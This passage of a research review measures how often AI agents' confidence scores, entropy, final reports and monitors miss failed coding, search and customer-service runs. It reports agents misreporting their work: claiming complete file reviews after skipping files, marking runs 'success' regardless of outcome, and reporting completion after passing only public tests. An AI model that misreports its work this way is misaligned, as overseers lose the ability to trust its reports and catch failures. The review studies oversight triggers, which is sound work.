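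Confidence fell over the run in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's. The paper calls this "cold feet". The drop occurred in both successful and failing runs, and the two groups' average estimates stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout.

Claude's estimates show why a low miss rate can be misleading. At the 75% mark, the mean estimate is 0.17, so at most 24% of the estimates can be 0.7 or higher (a larger share would raise the mean above 0.17). A trigger that fires below 0.7 would therefore miss at most about a quarter of the failures, but it would fire on at least 76% of all runs. With an AUROC of 0.52, this is little better than picking the same number of runs at random. Confidence even fell slightly more in Claude's successful runs (by 0.46) than in its failing ones (by 0.38). Gemini is the only model whose AUROC rose during the run.

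Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in confidence. They tested ten older models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark, and asked the working agent itself for an estimate after every tool call. All of Anthropic's Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because confidence grew quickly on the tasks they would solve, then fell below its starting level as confidence slowly caught up on the tasks they would fail. Most of the OpenAI models got slightly better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

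The studies may disagree partly because they elicit confidence differently. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimator judges another instance's unfinished work and is prompted to look for signs of confusion. Whatever the reason, a confidence threshold that works early in a run may not work later, and the direction of the change depends on the setup.

### Does looking for bugs add information?

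A bug-finding review could lower the miss rate in two ways. It could lower every estimate by about the same amount, which an operator could match without the review by raising the threshold. Or it could lower the estimates for failing patches more than those for working patches, which would give the operator new information.

Kaddour and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the estimates fell between the standard and the bug-finding review:

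| Model | Average fall, successful patches | Average fall, failing patches | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the instruction to look for bugs only shifted the estimates down. Recalibrating the standard estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding review. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failing patches than on passing ones, which suggests that the review found real problems, but neither difference is statistically significant.

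In one case, the bug-finding reviewer clearly did find a problem. A task for the book catalog OpenLibrary required search results to include an extra identifier, and the patch added it to the list of fields that the search fetches. The standard reviewer estimated the patch's chance of success at 0.85. The bug-finding reviewer read further, noticed that a later function would still drop the field from the output, and estimated 0.25. The patch failed. This extra reading raises the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

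For GPT, the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gives an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the lower. The higher estimate would probably be the better choice with a quota, which depends only on the order of the estimates. At a fixed cut-off, however, it misses at least as many failures as either estimate alone, because it is never lower than either.

Using a reviewer from a different company didn't clearly help either, though each test had only 25 patches. GPT's mean estimate was 0.74 for its own patches and 0.51 for Gemini's, but its AUROC on Gemini's patches was only 0.39, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Gemini's mean estimate was higher for GPT's patches (0.91) than for its own (0.72).

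### The agent's final report as a confidence signal

Most operators read the agent's final message instead of asking it for a probability. In that message, the agent reports either that the work is done or that something is still wrong, so the message can serve as a confidence score with two levels.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software projects, four times each. Each project consists of 5 to 15 requests, such as building an interpreter for one version of a programming language and then upgrading it to the next. The agent has two to four hours per request and always continues from its own earlier code. The paper calls each request a step, but this section calls it a stage because it involves many agent actions. A stage fails if the code fails any check in a hidden test program, and 65% of all stages failed.

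Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified a sample of 2,157 final reports without being given the test results. The agent reported completion and named no shortcoming in 52% of the failed stages and 73% of the passed stages.

Suppose an operator accepts every stage with such a clean report and checks the others. For 1,000 stages, this gives:

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report (accepted) | 338 | 256 | 594 |
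| Anything else (checked) | 312 | 94 | 406 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The trigger misses 52% of the failures. It requires 406 checks, 94 of them on stages that passed. With the same number of checks, choosing stages at random would miss 59% of the failures, and a perfect signal would miss 38%. The final report therefore achieves about a third of the possible improvement over chance.

Part of that improvement may come from detecting missing final reports, which software can do easily. The agent ended without a report in 19% of the failed stages. In another 26% it named specific problems, and in 3% it blamed the time limit. An operator who checked only those last two groups would miss about 71% of the failures.

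The signal is much better for some current models than for others. The failure rate among clean reports divided by the overall failure rate gives the miss rate relative to chance:

| Model | Failed, all stages | Failed, clean reports | Miss rate relative to chance (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | 0.95 |
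| All nine | 65% | 57% | 0.88 |

Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed stages, so its miss rate is at most 32%. Fable 5.1's miss rate is at most 48%. The other seven models named gaps in at most 37% of their failed stages. Grok's final reports are almost no help in predicting whether the work passed.

These figures depend on labels assigned by one of the nine models that wrote the reports. A second round of labeling on 209 of the stages agreed with the first in 94.5% of cases, which shows that the labels are consistent but not that they are correct. The definition of failure is also strict. In the projects about making code faster, 88% of the failed stages had code that produced correct output but wasn't faster than the reference solution.

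Zeng and colleagues found that agents often stop once the public tests or their own tests pass. In a project to build a web-page layout engine, Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. The public tests included 2 cases of this kind, and the hidden tests included 22. Tests that the agent writes are no safer, because an agent that misreads the specification will repeat the mistake in its tests. An agent can therefore report accurately on what it checked but be wrong that the code works.

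The previous stage's result predicts whether a stage will pass better than the agent's report does. Stages passed 70% of the time when the previous stage had passed and 14% when it had failed, compared with 43% with a clean report and 23% without one. But an operator can use the previous stage's result only after testing that stage properly.

In other tasks, the agent's final report misstates what it did, not just whether it succeeded. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and recorded which ones they opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80% of these incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap, with rates from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A trigger that relied on the agent to disclose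 skipped files would miss these cases. An operator can catch them without a confidence score by checking the log of tool calls, which shows which files the agent opened.

An even cruder signal is whether the agent submitted a patch at all. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and solved 44% of them, so a check that flags only runs without a patch would miss all of its failures. Llama 4 submitted a patch in 99% of runs and solved 18%, so the check would miss 99% of its failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in 70% of runs and solved 50%. The check would miss only 40% of its failures, because it often ended without a patch when it couldn't solve the task.

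Rerunning the agent wouldn't reveal many of these failures. For GPT-5, 68% of the failing runs were on tasks where it submitted a wrong patch all five times, and the wrong patches for the same task resembled each other far more than patches for different tasks did.

### Scoring each command before it runs

Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, score each tool call before it runs, using the token probabilities that a small second model, Qwen3-4B, assigns to the agent's text. A simple classifier computes the score from the probabilities for the latest three steps. If the score is below a threshold, a gate blocks the call and prompts the agent to plan again. This can stop a bad command before it runs, whereas a score for the finished patch comes too late.

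A step here is one tool call, and it fails if it returns an error code. An edit that introduces a bug usually runs without an error, so it is not counted as a failure. A test that reproduces the user's bug may be counted as one, even though running it was the right thing to do. These failure labels therefore differ from human judgments of where a coding run first went wrong.

The main tests used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, as the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57. The small model reached 0.61 without training and 0.77 after training on the agent's past runs, while a method that uses the agent's own token probabilities reached 0.82. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older closed model, the small model reached 0.69 after training on Qwen's runs and 0.76 after training on Claude's. An operator would therefore do best to train it on runs from the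 agent in use.

Grotov and Malykh report what share of failing calls the gate blocks, which gives the miss rate directly:

| | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code (data analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing calls without the gate | 21% | 14% |
| Failing calls that the gate misses | 28% | 31% |
| Working calls that it blocks | 14% | 16% |
| All calls that it blocks (derived) | 26% | 23% |
| Failing calls with the gate | 15% | 6% |
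| Tasks solved, without and with the gate | 49%, 44% | 64%, 63% |

A random gate that blocked as many calls would miss 74% and 77% of the failures, so this gate's miss rates are among the lowest relative to chance for any agent score so far. But the 28% miss rate is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the paper. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.77 gives a miss rate of about 51% when the gate blocks 14% of working calls. And if the gate stopped 72% of the failing calls, only 8% of the calls it let through would fail, not 15%. New calls that the agent wrote after a block may account for the difference, if about a third of them failed. Otherwise, the true miss rate would be close to 57%. The figures for DA-Code are more consistent with each other. All the results come from single runs, without confidence intervals.

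The gate reduced token use by 14% on SWE-bench Verified and 19% on DA-Code, but it didn't help the agent solve more tasks. One reason is that it blocks many working calls. Runs in the training data average about 33 calls. At the rates for SWE-bench Verified, about 7 of those 33 would fail, and the gate would block 5 of the 7, along with 3 or 4 calls that would have worked.

The choice of tokens used in the score also matters. Grotov and Malykh traced the small model's entropy through 500 runs, half with successful actions and half with failing ones. Entropy is high while the agent reasons in prose and drops sharply when it starts writing the tool call, because the syntax leaves few choices. On average, failing steps have higher entropy than successful ones during the reasoning but lower entropy during the call. A trigger that fires on high average entropy in the call alone would therefore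 tend to miss failing steps. Averaging over both parts partly cancels the two differences, and in the tests on SWE-bench Verified, combining the parts lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71.

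## Web search and document retrieval

When a search leads to the wrong page, it returns ordinary text rather than the error code that a failed command often returns, so the agent may see no sign that it is reading about the wrong thing. Resampling doesn't help much if every sample relies on that page.

### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) measures how often high-confidence answers fail in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program finds passages related to a question and a language model answers from them. Julka used GPT-4o-mini and six sets of questions on medicine and Wikipedia topics, ran retrieval and answering five times per question, and grouped the answers by meaning. The paper counts failures by final answer rather than by step. An answer fails if it doesn't match the reference answer, usually according to a judge model.

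Julka calls an error silent if all five answers have the same meaning and a numerical comparison of their text finds no variation. The study covers three systems. The first, dense retrieval, picks the passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's. The second, an adaptive system, starts by looking for the question's people, places and things in a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities and relations extracted from the same documents. If the graph offers little, the system falls back on dense retrieval. The third, a stress test, uses only the graph.

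| Retrieval | Wrong answers | Silent | All five mean the same | At least four of five mean the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 280 | 59% | 67% | 84% |
| Adaptive | 339 | 42% | 52% | 69% |
| Graph only (stress test) | 211 | 84% | 88% | 92% |

Checking for disagreement could therefore catch at most 41% of the errors under dense retrieval, 58% under adaptive retrieval and 16% in the stress test. The last two columns show the miss rates of more practical triggers. With dense retrieval, a trigger that fires on any difference in meaning misses 67% of errors, and one that allows a single differing answer misses 84%.

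One question was which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the retrieval program chose Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five samples gave that answer.

Julka explains this with a formula. If c stands for a set of retrieved passages, then:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, c) × P(c | question)

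If retrieval returns the same set of passages 95% of the time, the probability of any answer is within 5 percentage points of what it would be if the model always saw those passages. Sampling more answers therefore mostly measures how consistently the model reads those passages, and can't determine what it would have answered from a better page.

The retrieval logs fit this explanation. The average overlap between passages retrieved in repeated runs, where 1 means identical passages, was 0.83 to 1.00 for dense retrieval. For the adaptive system, which had fewer silent errors, it was 0.52 to 0.80 on five of the six question sets. In 158 of the stress test's 178 silent errors, however, the graph returned nothing and the model gave the same answer from memory five times, so the 84% mainly reflects missing rather than misleading evidence.

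Drawing 20 samples instead of five changed little. On 100 questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, 68% of the errors under dense retrieval were still silent, and 86% had at most one sample that disagreed. With five samples on a larger set of these questions, 79% of the errors were silent. In the stress test on clinical questions, all 24 wrong answers with empty retrieval remained unanimous. Resampling also fails to expose errors by the function-calling agents that repeat the same call each time.

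Julka also reports error rates after a system withholds the 20% of answers with the most variation. For the adaptive system, the miss rate derived from these figures ranges from 33% on clinical questions, which had only 12 errors, to 78% on one of the Wikipedia sets. Across all six sets it is 69%, compared with 80% for random checking and 44% for a perfect score. In the stress test it is 82% to 86%, slightly worse than random checking.

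Other checks can catch some of these errors. Julka compared the answer with the retrieved passages and tested whether the graph connects the question to the answer. At least one of these checks flagged 134 of the adaptive system's 141 silent errors. However, the graph check flagged at least 65% of all answers, right or wrong, so a high catch rate is unsurprising. A rule that accepts an answer only if every check passes let through 86 of 1,117 answers. These included 7 of the 339 wrong answers (2%), but the operator has to review the remaining 92% of all answers.

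Asking GPT-4o-mini for its confidence worked well when retrieval returned nothing. In the clinical stress test, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.23 for variation among the samples. On questions that combine several articles, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.49 under adaptive retrieval. Retrieving a wrong page can apparently make the model confident when an empty result would not.

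### Confidence in the middle of a search

A search agent can recover from a bad page because it chooses what to look up next. *Last Step Matters* tested whether confidence during the search predicts how the run will end. It used five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on three benchmarks: BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web, its Chinese counterpart, and expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls to search Google and read pages, and they stated a confidence from 0 to 100 in each call. A run fails if its final answer is wrong. The study has no labels for individual steps.

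The AUROC of stated confidence averages about 0.60 halfway through a run, is still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, and rises to 0.85 at the last step. Token-probability scores do worse throughout. The published precision and recall give the miss rate at two thresholds. The other columns are based on an assumed failure rate of 62%, which is the average. They are approximate because precision and recall are averages over 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

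| Point in the run | Threshold | Runs flagged (derived) | Failing runs missed | Chance | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 57% | 38% | 43% | 9% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 93% | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| Last step | 0.8 | 30% | 54% | 70% | 52% |
| Last step | 0.9 | 54% | 24% | 46% | 14% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the trigger misses more failures at the last step than halfway through, but only because it flags runs about half as often there. Of the runs it flags at the last step, 95% fail, so it could catch few more failures with that number of checks. Halfway through, it is only slightly better than picking runs at random.

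The paper's explanation is that agents often change direction. In one example, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched twice for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidences of 70 and 65. Then it searched for headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize (60), and then combined both clues (55). This fourth search led to the right person, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 85, 90 and 95 as the agent read about him. A trigger with a threshold of 0.85 would have fired only on the first four searches, including the fourth, which found the answer despite having the lowest confidence.

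Early confidence thus often concerns a direction that the agent later abandons, so a high or low value doesn't establish whether the run will succeed. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contain at least one such switch of direction, and the average is 8.5 per run. For one of the models, GLM-4.7, the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last switch and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it, depending on how hard the questions were. This comparison can't isolate the effect of switching, because five steps later the agent has also read more and is closer to the end. An operator also can't use it directly, because it isn't clear which switch was the last until the run is over.

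These confidence scores are responses to a prompt about whether a step will bring useful information, not whether the run will succeed. Halfway through a run, mean confidence is 77%, while 31% of runs eventually succeed. A search can have a 77% chance of finding something useful in a run that has a 31% chance of success, so this gap doesn't necessarily show overconfidence, though the paper treats it that way.

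With two alternative prompts, one model estimated the probability that its current path would lead to the right answer. On two benchmarks, the signal was again weak early in a run and strengthened sharply toward the end, so the wording alone doesn't explain the pattern. But none of the prompts had a model judge whether the step was a mistake. The AUROC of 0.60 therefore measures how well confidence predicts the outcome of a run, and is little evidence of how well it would detect a bad search.

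The best time to ask an agent for its confidence may be just before it writes its answer. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that small research agents' confidence was a better signal after the last retrieval than after answering.

Confidence is more useful midway through command-line tasks. For three of the models, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Half of these runs contained a switch, with an average of about two. The proposed reason is that commands change files, so an agent can't switch approaches as freely as it can abandon a search. However, the confidence estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected during unfinished coding runs were mostly close to chance, so this advantage may not extend to other coding tasks or other ways of asking for confidence.

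For search, it is better to let the agent finish before acting on low confidence. *Last Step Matters* compared AUQ, which makes the agent reconsider a step when its confidence is low, with a method that lets the agent finish and restarts the task if the final confidence is below 0.9. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps on all three benchmarks. This works because searching leaves nothing to undo, whereas an agent that has already rebooked a flight can't simply start over.

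An operator who needs an earlier warning could monitor the agent's behavior instead of its stated confidence. GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs for repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. Under the bell-curve assumption, a trigger that flags 10% of successful runs at that point would miss about 73% of failing runs using the monitor and 86% using stated confidence. At the end of the run, it would miss about 52% using the monitor and 20% using stated confidence.

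### Entropy at intermediate steps and at the answer

In *ExpSeek*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labeled individual steps. Their system gives a web agent advice when the average entropy of the tokens in a step, including its reasoning, is high. To choose the entropy thresholds, they ran the agent five times on each of 170 questions about the content of websites. A larger model compared failed runs with successful runs on the same question and marked each step of the failed runs as right or wrong. Every step of a successful run counted as right.

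For Qwen3-8B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 at intermediate steps and 0.72 at answer steps. Zhang and colleagues also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, at any entropy threshold, between the share of wrong steps above the threshold and the share of right steps above it. The distance was 0.20 for intermediate steps and 0.38 for answer steps. Even without the bell-curve assumption, M is at least 1 − f − D, where D is the distance and f is the share of right steps that set off the trigger.

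| | Intermediate steps | Answer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible M if 10% of right steps set off the trigger | 70% | 52% |
| M under the bell-curve assumption | 80% | 68% |
| Lowest possible M if 30% of right steps do | 50% | 32% |
| M under the bell-curve assumption | 53% | 38% |

Entropy is less informative at intermediate steps because a good agent explores, and its entropy can be high even when its search is sensible. Labeling errors may add to the problem, because a useless search counts as right if the run eventually succeeded, and the larger model may have misjudged some steps in the failed runs.

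ExpSeek's thresholds come from a curve that converts entropy into a probability that the step is wrong, with the threshold set where this probability reaches 50%. Because the estimate is uncertain, Zhang and colleagues repeated it on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the middle 95% of the results as a range. The trigger never fires below this range and always fires above it. Within the range, the chance of firing rises linearly with entropy.

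For Qwen3-8B, the entropy range is 0.314 to 0.413 at intermediate steps and 0.225 to 0.257 at answer steps. An entropy of 0.35 sets off the trigger 36% of the time at an intermediate step and every time at an answer step. For Qwen3-32B, the ranges are 0.877 to 1.384 and 0.714 to 0.820, so an operator has to estimate them again for each model. The 50% cut-off is also lenient, since a step with an estimated 40% chance of being wrong would usually go ahead without advice. The trigger also can't fire on two steps in a row, so it misses a second mistake that comes right after the first.

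Advice triggered by entropy raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 32% to 42%. But advice on a fixed schedule, given at every opportunity with the same one-step pause, worked about as well, so the gain doesn't show that entropy identifies the steps where the agent goes wrong. Accuracy with the fixed schedule was 39% on one benchmark and 36% on another, compared with 37% on both with the entropy trigger. The agent did need far fewer steps with the entropy trigger.

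### Stated confidence after searching and after running code

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared how search and code execution affect an agent's confidence in wrong answers. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, in three setups: answering without tools, using a tool when prompted to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning. The search agents answered factual questions (NQ and HotpotQA), and the code agents solved mathematics problems (AIME and MATH-500).

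The table shows mean confidence on the questions that all three setups got wrong. The last column is calculated from those means. If mean confidence on wrong answers is 0.967, at most 22% of them can be below 0.85, because a larger share would pull the mean below 0.967 even if every other answer had a confidence of 1. A trigger that fires below 0.85 would therefore miss at least 78% of the wrong answers.

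| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool | Lowest possible miss rate at 0.85, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 65% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 78% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 19% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 27% |

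Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and code execution lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search almost always returns something, and the agent may mistake a passage that shares words with the question for evidence.

This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the task, because the search agents never did mathematics and the code agents never answered factual questions. Code also lowered confidence from a very high starting point, and the trained code agents' mean confidence in wrong answers was still almost 0.9.

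Training can make a search agent's confidence more informative. Xuan and colleagues rewarded agents for correct answers and for confidence that matched the result. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's AUROC on NQ from 0.60 to 0.70. Under the bell-curve assumption, a trigger that flags 10% of correct answers would then miss 71% of the wrong ones instead of 82%.

Another version of the reward made the agent's failures easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.94 (a miss rate of about 18%), but the agent's accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. Under that reward, a wrong answer with zero confidence is not penalized and gets the same reward as a correct answer with zero confidence.

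High confidence in wrong answers is also common in much stronger models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the relevant evidence was buried, the agents stated a confidence of about 80 or higher in 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) under the original scoring. After a provisional review of which answers were wrong, the share fell to about 50%. A trigger that flags only answers with confidence below 80 would miss roughly half to three-quarters of these errors, depending on the scoring.

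OpenAI's model stated an average confidence of about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. If those rounded figures are exact, at most 10% of its answers can have a confidence below 80, while 18% are wrong. The trigger, which flags answers with confidence below 80, would therefore miss at least 44% of the wrong answers, even if every answer it flagged were wrong.

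## Household, shopping and customer-service agents scored against the task outcome

Studies of household, shopping and customer-service agents usually compare confidence at each step, or over the whole run, with the outcome of the task. Oh and colleagues found labels for individual turns in only four of 44 agent benchmarks.

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the ideal step score under this design as the probability that the task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. This differs from the probability that the current action is right. One could measure the ideal score by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting the successes.

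With outcome labels, sound steps count as failures, as in the booking log, so even a trigger that catches every mistake can look bad. Suppose a household agent has to put a washed mug on the desk. The numbers are its confidence in each action:

| Step | Action | Confidence | Wrong in itself? | Part of a failed task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the cupboard | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Takes out a mug | 0.95 | No | Yes |
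| 3 | Carries it to the sink | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| 4 | Washes it | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Puts it on a shelf and stops | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |

A trigger with a threshold of 0.85 fires only at step 5, where the mistake is. If only incorrect steps count as failures, its miss rate is 0%. If every step of the failed task counts as a failure, it misses four of five, or 80%, although checking those four steps would have found nothing to fix.

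### Training step confidence on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to state its probability of eventual success at every step. The training used ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated store where the agent must buy a product that fits an instruction). The reward for confidence has the same form as HyperClick's, but the target is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If 30% of runs succeed from a given step, the expected reward at that step is highest when the model states a confidence of 0.3.

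The first experiments used recorded runs. The miss rates below use the bell-curve assumption and a trigger that flags 10% of the steps from successful runs:

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after | Miss rate before and after (derived) | AUROC of step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 89%, 73% | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 84%, 67% | 0.855 |
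| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 92%, 43% | 0.799 |

Part of the improvement comes from getting the model to state a confidence at all. The untrained model often omitted it, and Hathidara used 0.5 in those cases. On the steps where the untrained model did give a number, its AUROC was already 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. The WebShop result is based on only about 20 successful steps.

A bigger problem is that a formula using only the step number and output length beats the trained confidence in two of the three environments (last column). The step number is predictive because successful runs end early, so a late step almost always belongs to a failing run. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 in the three environments, while the untrained confidence was close to chance.

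Hathidara also trained the agent on its own live runs in ALFWorld. About 20% of the untrained agent's runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs last much longer. Labeling each step by its run's outcome therefore marks 94% of steps as failures. If the system checked 30% of steps, it would miss 68% of these failures even with a perfect confidence score. Of the 10% of steps where the trained agents were most confident, 70–73% still belonged to failed runs.

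The first three steps allow a fairer comparison because long runs don't dominate there. If the system runs the most confident quarter of these steps unchecked and checks the rest, the success rates Hathidara reports give a miss rate of 20% before training and 17–18% after it. Choosing the unchecked quarter at random would give 25%.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A confidence score can predict outcomes because it reflects how hard each task is, or because it drops when an attempt goes wrong. For example, suppose an agent succeeds in five of six attempts at an easy task and one of six attempts at a hard task. It states a confidence of 0.8 at every step of the easy task and 0.2 at every step of the hard one. If all attempts have the same length, the AUROC is 0.83, which looks good. But a trigger that fires when confidence is below 0.5 would fire at every step of the hard task, even in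 the successful attempt, and would miss the failed attempt at the easy task.

Such a score could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but a trigger that acts at individual steps needs confidence that changes when something goes wrong during a run.

Hathidara separates the two effects by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. On the first three steps in ALFWorld, this within-task AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterward, depending on the reward. None of these changes was statistically significant, and only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts. The between-task AUROC, which replaces each step's confidence with the task's average, rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897.

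The training mainly taught the agent to recognize hard tasks sooner. Before training, the agent stated a confidence of 0.50 at the first step of every task when tested without random sampling. After training, its first stated confidence, given before it had seen the result of any action, ranked steps with an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.700.

In TextWorld, the overall within-task AUROC after training was only 0.506, compared with 0.517 for a version trained without the confidence reward. However, on tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps.

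### Customer service and values below 0.5

The tau-bench family of benchmarks simulates customer service. In the original version, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes it, an agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes records for an airline or an online shop. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, used its successor, tau2-bench, to test how well two scores for a whole run predict the outcome. The agent was Qwen3.5-27B:

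| Domain | Sequence probability | Stated confidence | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.205 | 0.485 | 0.441 |
| Retail | 0.301 | 0.523 | 0.472 |

Stated confidence is close to chance whether it is scored as a predictor of success or of failure. The direction matters a great deal for sequence probability, which has an AUROC of 0.205. If the AUROC measures how well high probability predicts success, the failed run had the higher probability in about 80% of pairs of one failed and one successful run. If Ma and colleagues instead scored high probability as a predictor of failure, its AUROC for predicting success would be 0.795, which would make it a useful score.

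The paper doesn't state which outcome counts as positive. It calls sequence probability a confidence signal, which favors the first reading, but it also describes the results as close to random guessing, and 0.205 is not. A later table gives 0.547 for the same model, score and benchmark, which fits neither reading. Oh and colleagues state that they treat low token probability as a predictor of failure. On retail tasks they got 0.597 for GPT-4.1 and 0.469 for Kimi-K2.5, so their results don't support a strong relationship in either direction.

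If the first reading is correct, changing the threshold won't fix the trigger. Under the bell-curve assumption, a rule that fires on low probability and flags 10% of successful runs would miss 99% of failures in the airline domain and 98% in retail. Firing on high probability instead would lower these figures to 55% and 71%. As with the second model's likelihood score, the operator would need labeled examples to choose the direction. Failed runs could plausibly have higher probability than successful ones, because failing agents often repeat themselves and repeated text is easy for a model to predict.

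Ma and colleagues propose a score called RUPA, which carries forward uncertainty from earlier steps that the current step depends on, such as a failed tool call or a repeated action. On tau2-bench, RUPA raises the AUROC for Qwen3.5-27B from 0.547 to 0.677. The choice of agent makes a larger difference, as plain sequence probability reaches 0.827 for Gemma4-31B but only 0.488 for GPT-oss-120B.

Some agents also report their own outcome, but these reports can be useless for flagging failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes two kinds of agent that write "success" in a status field whenever they finish a run in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps. A check that relies on this field misses every failure among the finished runs. The paper also describes simple classifiers trained on customer-service transcripts to detect false claims of success. One based on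 word frequencies had an average AUROC of 0.90 on agents that weren't in its training data, but only 0.70 on a domain that wasn't.

### Overconfidence late in a run

Judging a finished run can be too easy a test because the transcript may already show whether the agent failed. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) excludes ALFWorld from its main comparison for this reason. Confidence during the run is more relevant to a trigger, but in search tasks it predicted the outcome well only near the end.

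Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the task would succeed. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, with up to six steps per question, and ALFWorld, with up to 50. The gap below is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence:

| Agent and task | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
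|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

(The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 steps.)

Overconfidence grows at later steps because the longest runs are mostly failures and the agents don't lower their estimates enough. With Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of HotpotQA runs that took three steps succeeded, but only 13% of runs that reached the sixth step did. Pooling all steps hides this growth because early underconfidence cancels part of the late overconfidence. Recalibrating this model's confidence on the pooled steps cut its calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the gaps between confidence and success rate at late steps almost unchanged.

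Llama's late gap implies a mean stated probability of at least 0.83 over steps 41 to 50, so at most a third of those steps can have a confidence below 0.5. A trigger with that threshold would miss at least two-thirds of the late steps in failing runs. Over all steps, Llama's stated probability had an AUROC of 0.293 for predicting success. The direction of the AUROC is clear here, and a value below 0.5 means the trigger would do worse than random checking. The step number alone had an AUROC of 0.768.

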